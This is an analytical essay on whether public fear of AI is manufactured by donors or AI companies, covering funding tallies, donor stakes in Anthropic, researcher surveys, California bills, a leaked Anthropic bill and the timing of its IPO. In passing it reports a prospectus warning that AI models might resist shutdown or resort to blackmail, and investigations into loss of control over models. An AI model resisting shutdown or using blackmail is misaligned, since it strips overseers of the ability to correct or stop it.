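Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map puts the funding at about $2.88 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Coefficient Giving mainly gives away the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The notes to Weiss-Blatt's earlier tally, $1.6 billion at the end of 2024, show why it is a mistake to present such a number as the budget of a publicity campaign, as people who quote one usually do.

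About $665 million of the $1.6 billion, or over 40%, came from a single gift of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency, which the Future of Life Institute converted into dollars. The tally included the full amount the institute received, whether or not it had spent any of it. Weiss-Blatt herself had earlier put the institute's entire 2021 budget at 4 million euros.

Another $780 million or so came from Open Philanthropy. She reached that figure by adding three categories of grant, two of which are labeled "global catastrophic risks" rather than AI. She considers the two labels equivalent, but some of that money may have gone to work on other catastrophes.

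The new total is also hard to reconcile with past spending. Coefficient's 71% comes to a little over $2 billion, more than two and a half times the figure for 2024. Yet Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna had given just over $4 billion to all causes by late 2025, with the largest share going to global health, such as malaria control and clean water. Both figures can be right if Coefficient made very large grants in 2026, or if the $2 billion includes commitments, other donors' money or work on other dangers. Anyone who wants to use the $2 billion as a measure of past spending on AI needs to know which explanation is right. Wojick's *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All* cites with approval a narrower list on Weiss-Blatt's site of 36 groups that received almost half a billion dollars from Coefficient.

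A researcher who adds up what every organisation received will also count the same dollar again each time one organisation passes it to another. The Future of Life Institute, for example, gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, and *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) has a category for organisations that collect money to pass it on.

According to a New York Post column excerpted on bubbles.town, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, has published a rival count. It puts spending by the donors around Coefficient at $5.9 billion so far, twice Weiss-Blatt's total, and adds $37.8 billion in public pledges. The pledges make up most of the count, but money that nobody has spent yet cannot have caused the worry people already feel. The $5.9 billion is more than Moskovitz and Tuna had given to all causes by late 2025, so it must include other donors, and it may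 include other causes.

The clearest examples of spending on messages to the public in the notes of 2024 are two YouTube channels, Kurzgesagt, which received about $7.5 million from Open Philanthropy, and Rational Animations, which received about $4.3 million. Together they make up 1.5% of the $780 million, though Kurzgesagt makes videos on many scientific subjects. That share is a minimum, since other grantees also talk to the public. For comparison, Redwood Research, which does technical work on keeping AI systems under control, has a single grant of $36 million from Coefficient.

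Much funded work is policy work, such as drafting bills and briefing officials, which a critic might call messaging but a donor might call research. But for most of the decade, the donors' main audience was elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes social video for a mass audience as a recent change of strategy. If the donors manufactured anyone's opinion before then, it was probably that of officials and researchers.

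### What the donors own

Critics add that the donors profit from the fear they pay for. Several of the donors did invest in Anthropic. Forbes India reports that Moskovitz invested in the company's $124 million funding round in 2021, and that his and Tuna's stake was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. Anthropic's announcement of that round named Tallinn as the lead investor. Macroscopic Ventures, a smaller funder of safety work that gave away about $30 million in 2025, also invested in Anthropic's first two rounds, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*.

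Moskovitz and Tuna own no part of OpenAI, although their foundation gave its nonprofit $30 million in 2017. They moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna says they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". A rise in Anthropic's value no longer makes the couple richer, but it still increases the money available for grants, so groups that depend on those grants have some reason to want Anthropic to do well.

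Bass (2026) makes the most extreme version of the charge in a post on X demanding a congressional investigation. He alleges that a foundation's stake in Anthropic has grown to more than $7.7 billion, by his own estimate, and that METR, one of the two groups that assessed the Hugging Face attack, is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". The payroll is a figure of speech, because the foundation he describes supports organisations that in turn support METR. That indirect link could still make an evaluator reluctant to ruin Anthropic, which matters a good deal if METR's staff are to work inside the company as its outside evaluators.

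People in the movement worry about its funding too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are "pretty leveraged into AI". Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next wave of money at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two AI IPOs. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* quotes the policy writer Anton Leicht, who wants safety groups to diversify their funding before the newly rich staff of AI companies start giving.

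A donor with Anthropic shares gains from rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, but loses from a ban, a long pause or a public too frightened to use the product. Tallinn's stated priorities as a donor include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, which would be odd choices for someone trying to protect his shares. The shareholdings are a good reason to check whether grantees go easy on Anthropic, but they are weak evidence that anyone funded public fear for profit.

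### Belief, money and the other side's money

Donors may simply be funding what they already believe. Moskovitz and Tuna gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute about a decade ago, years before Anthropic existed and they could own shares in it. Tuna compares AI to nuclear power, where she thinks early accidents led to rules so strict that they stalled the industry. She says more thoughtful regulation at the start would have left more room for innovation. Even if her history is wrong, someone who wanted people to hate AI would not talk this way. Open Philanthropy similarly told Fortune that AI has enormous potential and also poses unprecedented risks.

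But the charge could be true even if the people giving the warnings believe them. Wojick, an adviser to CFACT, a group that campaigns against climate policy, argues that a bigger scare brings in more money. If he is right, donors reward the groups with the most alarming message, those groups hire more people, and after some years the movement is more alarmed than the evidence warrants, even though everyone in it is honest. The same process could affect companies that compete for investors by promising miracles, and think tanks that depend on industry money.

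Both sides should therefore count by the same rules. If a grant for technical safety research counts as money for fear, then gifts that show AI in a good light count as money for enthusiasm. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) lists several, including computing capacity that Jensen Huang and his wife donate to scientists and a $200 million commitment by the Gates Foundation and Anthropic to use Claude for health and farming. This broad rule would also count the companies' own advertising, and the industry's total would probably be far larger than the safety side's. A narrow rule that counted only political messages would shrink both totals. It would include the more than $100 million that investors and an OpenAI executive used to launch a super PAC (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*) and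 the safety money described in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

Sacks belongs to a small, connected network of his own. Marc Andreessen's firm helped launch that super PAC, and Gizmodo recounts that Andreessen was among the investors who rushed to praise Sacks when the New York Times reported in November 2025 on his business conflicts, which Sacks denied. Shapira calls All-In an "echo chamber" in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, a podcast by people who take the extinction risk seriously. If shared friends and money are a reason to treat many warnings as a single opinion, the same reasoning applies to reassurances.

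Sacks's main statistical evidence is that 83% of people in China see more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's funding. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which gives the same two figures, puts Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, though neither country is the main focus of the donors' efforts.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in defence of effective altruism, makes a different objection in Roytburg's article. He says most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. He also says that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". The same couple pay for malaria control, and nobody takes that as evidence that the danger of malaria is made up. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can count deaths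 from malaria, whereas estimates of extinction depend on judgment, which a biased choice of experts would distort. Still, such a bias is a reason to examine the experts' arguments more closely, and those arguments may be sound.

### Evidence of manufacture

Kayser-Bril compares today's AI companies with tobacco executives, but those executives are a better model for this charge than for his own because they planned their campaign together. To show that donors manufactured the fear of AI, a critic would need comparable evidence, such as a message in which the funders admit that the danger is small, grants conditional on a frightening conclusion, or researchers who lost their funding after publishing a reassuring one. Hidden funding would also count, especially if it paid for groups that claimed to be grassroots.

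Organising, hiring like-minded people, testing slogans and repeating them are ordinary advocacy, though they may still be propaganda, as the campaigns of churches, unions and car makers may be. The most suggestive item in *nirit.weiss-blatt's Techdirt Profile* is the stated purpose of the Future of Life Institute's grant to the Center for Humane Technology, which included "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk community". That shows an attempt to get people to speak alike, which makes their agreement less informative, but it does not show that they stopped believing what they said.

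Two of Weiss-Blatt's own observations count against the charge of manufacture. She accepts that Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area protest group that says AI will kill us all, is a loose collection of volunteers without the billionaires' money, although its members may well have picked up the idea from people who had that money. She also writes in her newsletter, as excerpted in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, that years of "human extinction" narratives failed to resonate with the public. If they failed, they can't have produced the public's fear. She replies that campaigners are changing their message, and this is the version of the charge most worth pursuing. A group that cares about extinction but talks about jobs or children because those subjects poll better is manufacturing fear if its staff privately think what it says about them is false. Otherwise, it is choosing which concerns to emphasize,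 as advocates do all the time.

Recent events are another possible explanation for public concern about AI, besides money. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor as saying that the salience of AI, meaning how much it matters to people compared with other issues, rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the piece and has also advised Tallinn's fund on its grants, attributes the rise to the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. Grants do not change opinion that quickly, but a decade of them may have determined which experts were ready to explain the news.

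## The case that the warnings are sincere

Critics of the companies and critics of the donors both explain the warnings by what somebody gains from them. Defenders of the warnings reply that the speakers mean what they say, and offer three pieces of evidence: several company leaders said the same things before they had companies, researchers outside the companies are worried too, and some people have given up money to speak. Each piece concerns different people, so neither Sam Altman's blog posts from 2015 nor Jacob Coxon's resignation can show that the other person is honest.

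### What the leaders said before they had companies

Dario Amodei's record goes back furthest. In October 2013, more than seven years before he co-founded Anthropic, he took part in a strategy discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how superintelligence might go wrong. Amodei had no job in the technology industry at the time. Joining the discussion shows that he took the question seriously, though not how likely he thought a catastrophe was. In July 2017, while working on safety at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race between laboratories and hoped they would cooperate instead. His September 2026 essay makes much the same proposal.

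Elon Musk told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to summoning a demon. He had already invested in two AI start-ups, DeepMind and Vicarious, so his defenders' frequent claim that he had no business interest in AI then is not quite right. But he said he invested to keep an eye on the technology rather than to earn a return, and he had no laboratory of his own to promote.

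Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he asked governments to regulate it. He and his co-founders announced OpenAI ten months later, but by May he was already emailing Musk, whose fear of AI was well known, to suggest a new AI project. In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk accused Altman of preying on that fear to get his support. Altman's post is therefore the weakest evidence of sincerity among the three early statements, since he may soon have had a use for it. In June 2015 he said that AI would most likely end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He may have been joking, but someone who believed in the danger and wanted the business anyway might also say this.

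These statements rule out the crudest version of the corporate story, in which companies invented the danger once they had something to sell. The idea is older than all of them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a 1993 essay by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, goes back to Karel Čapek's 1920 play about factory-made workers who wipe out humanity, but he thinks the industry has profited from stories its audience already knew.

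An honest fear in 2015 doesn't rule out exaggeration in 2026. Altman's statements have changed considerably. In November 2023 he said he didn't think people were going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, doesn't mention extinction. Two years later he backed Amodei's call to slow down. If he was exaggerating to raise money, it is odd that he grew calmer as the sums grew. A cynic could answer that the warnings had already attracted Musk and a staff of idealists, and that later investors wanted reassurance. He may also have changed his mind twice. In any case, his old posts are poor evidence of what he believes now. Amodei has been more consistent, although he also published a long, hopeful essay in October 2024, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer".

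### The survey of 1,580 researchers

The best evidence about people outside the companies comes from a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group with ties to the AI safety community. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has run it four times since 2016. The latest round went out in December 2024, but the results appeared only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the team analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

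Each respondent saw one of three versions of the main question, chosen at random. The general version asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second adds a limit of 100 years, and the third asks only about catastrophes that happen because people can't control advanced AI. On the general version, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A year earlier, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% on the general version in its survey of 2,778 researchers.

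The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. That makes it more useful for judging motive, since most respondents have no frontier model to advertise. In the 2023 round, the median answer was at least 5% among both academics and people in industry.

The survey does not support some defenders' conclusion that outsiders are just as concerned as the companies' own staff. Evan Hubinger estimated the chance that every human would die by 2036, while the survey's 10% has no deadline and also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The surveyed researchers also gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Someone who expects machines to reach that point in 2042 will find it hard to agree with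 Hubinger's estimate for 2036.

Critics have mostly focused on the response rate. Their conclusion about the 2023 round is the headline of a Scientific American article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A reader commenting on Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) explained that researchers who don't care about AI risk may not open a survey about it, and that they would have given lower answers. In the latest round, roughly 760 people, about 4% of those invited, gave a figure of 10% or more, and nobody knows what most of the other invitees think.

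Grace replies at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 round. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the team paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Her best argument comes from a question about how much respondents had previously thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who said "a little" or "very little", the median was still 5%, the same as for everyone, so activists flocking to the survey can't have produced that figure.

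If people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same number as everyone else, that is a good defence against the charge of bias, but it also means the number may owe little to expertise. Many people may say 5% when asked for the chance of something strange and terrible, because it sounds small but responsible. Grace discusses one study in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower. She knows of only one such result, and argues that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. She also concedes that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable. In her latest survey, the even-odds date was 2042 for automating every task but 2098 for automating every occupation.

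Extinction was also far from the respondents' greatest concern. Portfolio reports that 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making it easier to spread false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. This appears to be a 2025 survey by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues, which Grace criticises for its 4% response rate, so neither side can dismiss the other's survey for a low response rate alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risk areas that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got just 26.8%.

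These results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of eventual catastrophe and still worry mostly about deepfakes day to day. But the results make it misleading to present the 10% as the field's main message. The respondents also disagreed about what to do about the risk. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the current speed.

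### People who gave up money

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024. OpenAI wanted departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting about $2 million at risk. Vox, a news site, reported the terms the following month, and OpenAI then said it would not take back anybody's vested shares. He therefore seems to have lost less than he was prepared to lose, but his willingness to lose it is still evidence of his sincerity, because few people would risk most of their savings to advertise a company they had just left.

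Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure because his Anthropic shares had not yet vested and he kept his OpenAI shares. Claims that he gave up millions are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton probably lost little by leaving Google at 75, but he was calling his life's work dangerous, which scientists don't often do.

Such acts are fairly strong evidence that the people who leave are worried, but weaker evidence about everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands of people, so a few dozen could leave in alarm even if most of the staff thought the danger was remote. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. That is in tension with his more famous sentence about what "the people building AI" earnestly believe.

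People who stay at the laboratories can be sincere too. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that broadly agrees with Coxon, filmed interviews with current and former staff of the big laboratories and had published 12 of 22 when Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says in his interview that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. He puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. When asked about marketing, his colleague Mary Phuong invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary, a remark that a marketing department would probably have cut.

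### Who ends up in the sample

People who think AI will soon be enormously powerful have more reason to work on it than people who think it is a fad, and safety teams hire people who are already worried. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger as writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" That "we" refers to a group that formed partly around this belief, so its agreement is less informative than agreement among people picked at random from computer science departments.

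The effect of self-selection can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before anyone had spoken, attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of around 50% to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The median in the 2023 survey was 5%. Differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress account for some of the gap, but the paper also points to the kind of person who attends such events. Palisade admits to the same problem, since it found its interviewees through its own contacts and those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, many of them from safety teams.

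The risk estimates that circulated in September 2026 came from people who have worked at AI companies, and they don't all measure the same thing. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, though he was not giving odds of extinction.

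Selection also works in the other direction, since someone convinced that AI will kill everybody may refuse to work on it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 10% of the public. The field is therefore not well described as a group of pessimists reinforcing each other's despair.

Shared culture is a subtler problem. AI researchers read the same papers and follow the same people, so their answers are no more independent than those of experts who share a donor's outlook. The survey's median may have doubled between 2023 and 2024 because respondents had learned something about the technology, or because it had become respectable to mention extinction at conferences.

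### Experts who are not worried

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Bengio has also become a prominent campaigner, and has compared the industry's course to playing Russian roulette with humanity. LeCun thinks the fear of an AI takeover is absurd. He argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence and that engineers can build safe goals into whatever system eventually does. He knows the technology as well as the other two, so nobody can settle the question by citing the award.

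LeCun has interests of his own. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He now runs a company, valued at about $3 billion, that is developing an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors believe language models are a dead end.

The heads of several much larger companies have dismissed the danger too. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. In the New Yorker that year, Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never once worried about it. Defenders of the warnings see this as evidence that the warnings are sincere, because these men would presumably talk about extinction more if such talk were good for business.

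But they have different businesses. Huang sells chips to nearly everyone in the AI race, so anything that slows it reduces his sales. Zuckerberg's Meta has created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and plans to spend $65 million in 2026, according to Platformer.

### Belief and accuracy

Ball thinks the industry's leaders spent years promoting a myth of super-smart men whose creations the rest of us can't comprehend, and that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He doesn't accuse the industry of lying, but he complains that journalists took Coxon and Hubinger's word because the two make the technology, and hardly asked how they would know. The field's record gives some reason to ask. Ball recalls that some of the researchers who founded it in the 1950s expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades.

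Each step of the argument calls for different expertise. Researchers who train models are well placed to say how fast they are improving, because they know things that outsiders don't. Alignment researchers study whether a model's goals will stay what its makers intended, and they disagree. Whether a hostile system could then defeat everyone on Earth depends on biology, military logistics, power grids and the behaviour of frightened governments, and a background in machine learning helps little with those. The linguist Emily Bender is right to call for "many different kinds of expertise", but this applies to sceptics too, since linguists have no special knowledge of power grids either.

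Forecasters can be judged by their track records instead of their credentials. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific predictions about AI and later checks who was right. Portfolio reports that the institute's median expert expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. Over a few years, such a record can show whose judgment of the technology to trust. It can't directly test a forecast of extinction, and someone who predicts benchmark scores well may not be able to predict extinction.

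The evidence for sincerity is strong for Kokotajlo, Hinton and most of the safety researchers, good for Amodei, and mixed for Altman. Sincere warnings should raise a reader's estimate of the danger somewhat, because informed people are more likely to be frightened when there is something to fear. How much the estimate should rise depends on how well anyone can judge the danger. Hinton said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" in the same BBC interview in which he defended Hubinger's figure.

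## Whether warnings help or hurt the companies that issue them

An executive can fully believe a warning and still profit from it, so evidence of sincerity doesn't show whether warnings help the companies that issue them. Lobbying positions, dates and share prices are more useful evidence, and plenty of each is now available. Two California bills pushed the large companies to take positions, Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress, and Anthropic sold shares to the public.

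### Two California bills

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. If companies had been warning of disaster in order to get such rules, they should have supported the bill. OpenAI opposed it and argued that the rules should be federal, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency the year before. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments to soften the bill, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, also supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

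SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is milder. It requires companies that train the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Each violation carries a fine of at most $1 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by signing up to federal or European commitments. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

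Neither bill put direct duties on an ordinary start-up. If complying with SB 53 required a staff costing $3 million a year, that would be 0.6% of revenue for a company that had just reached the $500 million threshold. It would be less than 0.01% for Anthropic, which took in about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The smaller company would spend a far larger share of its revenue, as the capture argument holds, but 0.6% would not keep any company out of the market.

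OpenAI opposed the strict rules California proposed, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to capture regulators. Anthropic supported binding rules, which is more consistent with such a plan but equally consistent with a sincere belief in those rules.

### The bill that Anthropic wrote itself

An AI safety bill that Anthropic drafted and pitched to US lawmakers leaked in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the block, and no other federal agency could halt a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains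 that the bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Critics said this would cancel parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. In exchange, developers would publish safety frameworks and accept periodic checks by registered evaluators, whom they could pay.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the leaked draft. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from that summer, and might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. Hashim's newsletter, Transformer, belongs to the Tarbell Center, one of Dustin Moskovitz's grantees, so at least one group with an indirect stake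 in Anthropic criticized the company.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, is less critical of the draft. He calls it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, in remarks that Mowshowitz reprints in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He adds that a company might want to limit emergency shutdown powers if it feared that a hostile president would abuse them. Anthropic had reason to fear this, because the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

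Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that some members would not vote for a bill that left the states entirely free. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes at length a statement in which he promised to revise the part on state law. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

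David Sacks has complained that Amodei's lobbyists ask for something quite different from what Amodei writes. The leaked bill supports that complaint but undercuts his theory of regulatory capture, which requires heavy rules. Anthropic's lobbyists had asked for lighter rules than Amodei did in public, and a bill with weak enforcement protects Anthropic from the government more than from competitors. This is ordinary corporate lobbying, but it is embarrassing for a company that says the danger may be existential.

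Amodei's public programme of November is a more plausible case of regulatory capture. Sacks objects that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026, a repost of an Axios article). He gives the example of the many small custom models that businesses use, but these would be exempt because Amodei's outline covers only companies at or near the frontier. His objection is stronger for companies trying to reach the frontier, which would not be exempt.

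Unlike an audit, the waiting period in the outline would require companies to hold a new model for 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one. This would most slow the companies that rely most on their own models for research. Anthropic is one of them. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to have its models help build their successors. But a limit on every company also makes it harder for a rival to overtake the leader, so Anthropic could slow down without losing its position.

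Anthropic's support for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China fits the capture argument better. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a hostile opinion piece on the conservative site The Blaze, points out that Amodei has lobbied the Commerce Department and testified to Congress for these restrictions. They cost Anthropic little directly, while reducing Nvidia's sales and limiting Chinese competitors' access to computing power. They may also be good national security policy.

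### Warnings and the financial calendar

A blogger at Tech Trenches who uses Claude for programming and is unhappy with it argues in *Same Song, New Ticker* that the timing of Anthropic's warnings is suspicious. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed to sell shares, and three days later it published *When AI builds itself*. Amodei's first essay on slowing down came out on 12 September, and Anthropic released a new model ten days later. Its public prospectus followed on 26 October, two more models on 9 November and the share sale on 19 November. Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November. The blogger concedes that he can't prove anyone timed the warnings, but finds the dates persuasive.

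The timing is weaker evidence than he thinks, because Anthropic had so much going on that autumn. Between 1 September and 30 November, 70 of the 91 days fell within 11 days of one of those releases, the prospectus or the share sale. A warning published on a random day would therefore have had a 77% chance of looking suspicious by this standard. Even if a company that used warnings to raise money would always publish them within 11 days of such an event, each match would multiply the odds that Anthropic was doing this by only about 1.3.

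Amodei published his most hopeful essay in October 2024, about six weeks before Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, so optimism can be as commercially well timed as a warning. The September essay also followed the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, and neither event obviously helped a company preparing to sell shares.

OpenAI also filed confidentially for an IPO in June, but on 11 September, in the week of Coxon's post, Altman told Fortune that, with so much happening on safety, this was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). If fear attracted shareholders, that week should have been a very good time to list. However, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported in June that OpenAI was already considering a delay to get a higher valuation, so Altman may have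 had two reasons and given the one that sounded better. As of December 2026, OpenAI has not listed. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it would probably be ready in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

### What Anthropic told its investors

A prospectus describes a company to people who may buy its shares. Investors can sue if it contains a false statement or leaves out something important. An essay on an executive's website carries much less risk of a lawsuit.

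According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks, while SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company and went public in June, gave 38 of more than 250. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. But Jay Ritter, a finance professor, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public. Shareholders may sue over a danger the company left out but hardly ever over one it exaggerated, so lawyers include everything. The existential wording shows that Anthropic didn't hide the danger from investors, but it doesn't show that its directors think the danger is likely.

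If the danger of AI helped sell shares, the prospectus would have been the place to stress it, but Anthropic seems to have played it down there. Mowshowitz, who takes the extinction risk very seriously, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem and tries to sound like a normal company. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also told investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors, and that disagreement with its public positions could hurt the business.

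Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The $81 billion sale was the largest of its kind on record. The warnings do not seem to have raised or lowered the price. Prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, weeks after the alarm in September. They cut that to about $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and cut it again when technology shares fell in early November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's second essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much the essay contributed.

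In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest a different financial motive, which is that the companies may want a slowdown because they are spending too much. A truce would spare them from bidding ever higher for computing power, but it would not cancel what they have already ordered. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it can't cancel most of its cloud contracts. A company with commitments that large needs its revenue to grow quickly, and a slowdown puts that growth at risk.

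### What warnings have cost

Lists of the harm companies have suffered for their candour usually also include harm from other things going wrong. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation concerns hacking incidents and loss of control over models, according to coverage cited by thezvi. California's attorney general has also served OpenAI with a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack. Investigators would have been interested in both companies even if neither had ever mentioned the risk of extinction.

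Acting on warnings has delayed AI companies' models. OpenAI held back a new model in September after it did badly in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Claude Mythos from February to June. Anthropic has also postponed the start of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

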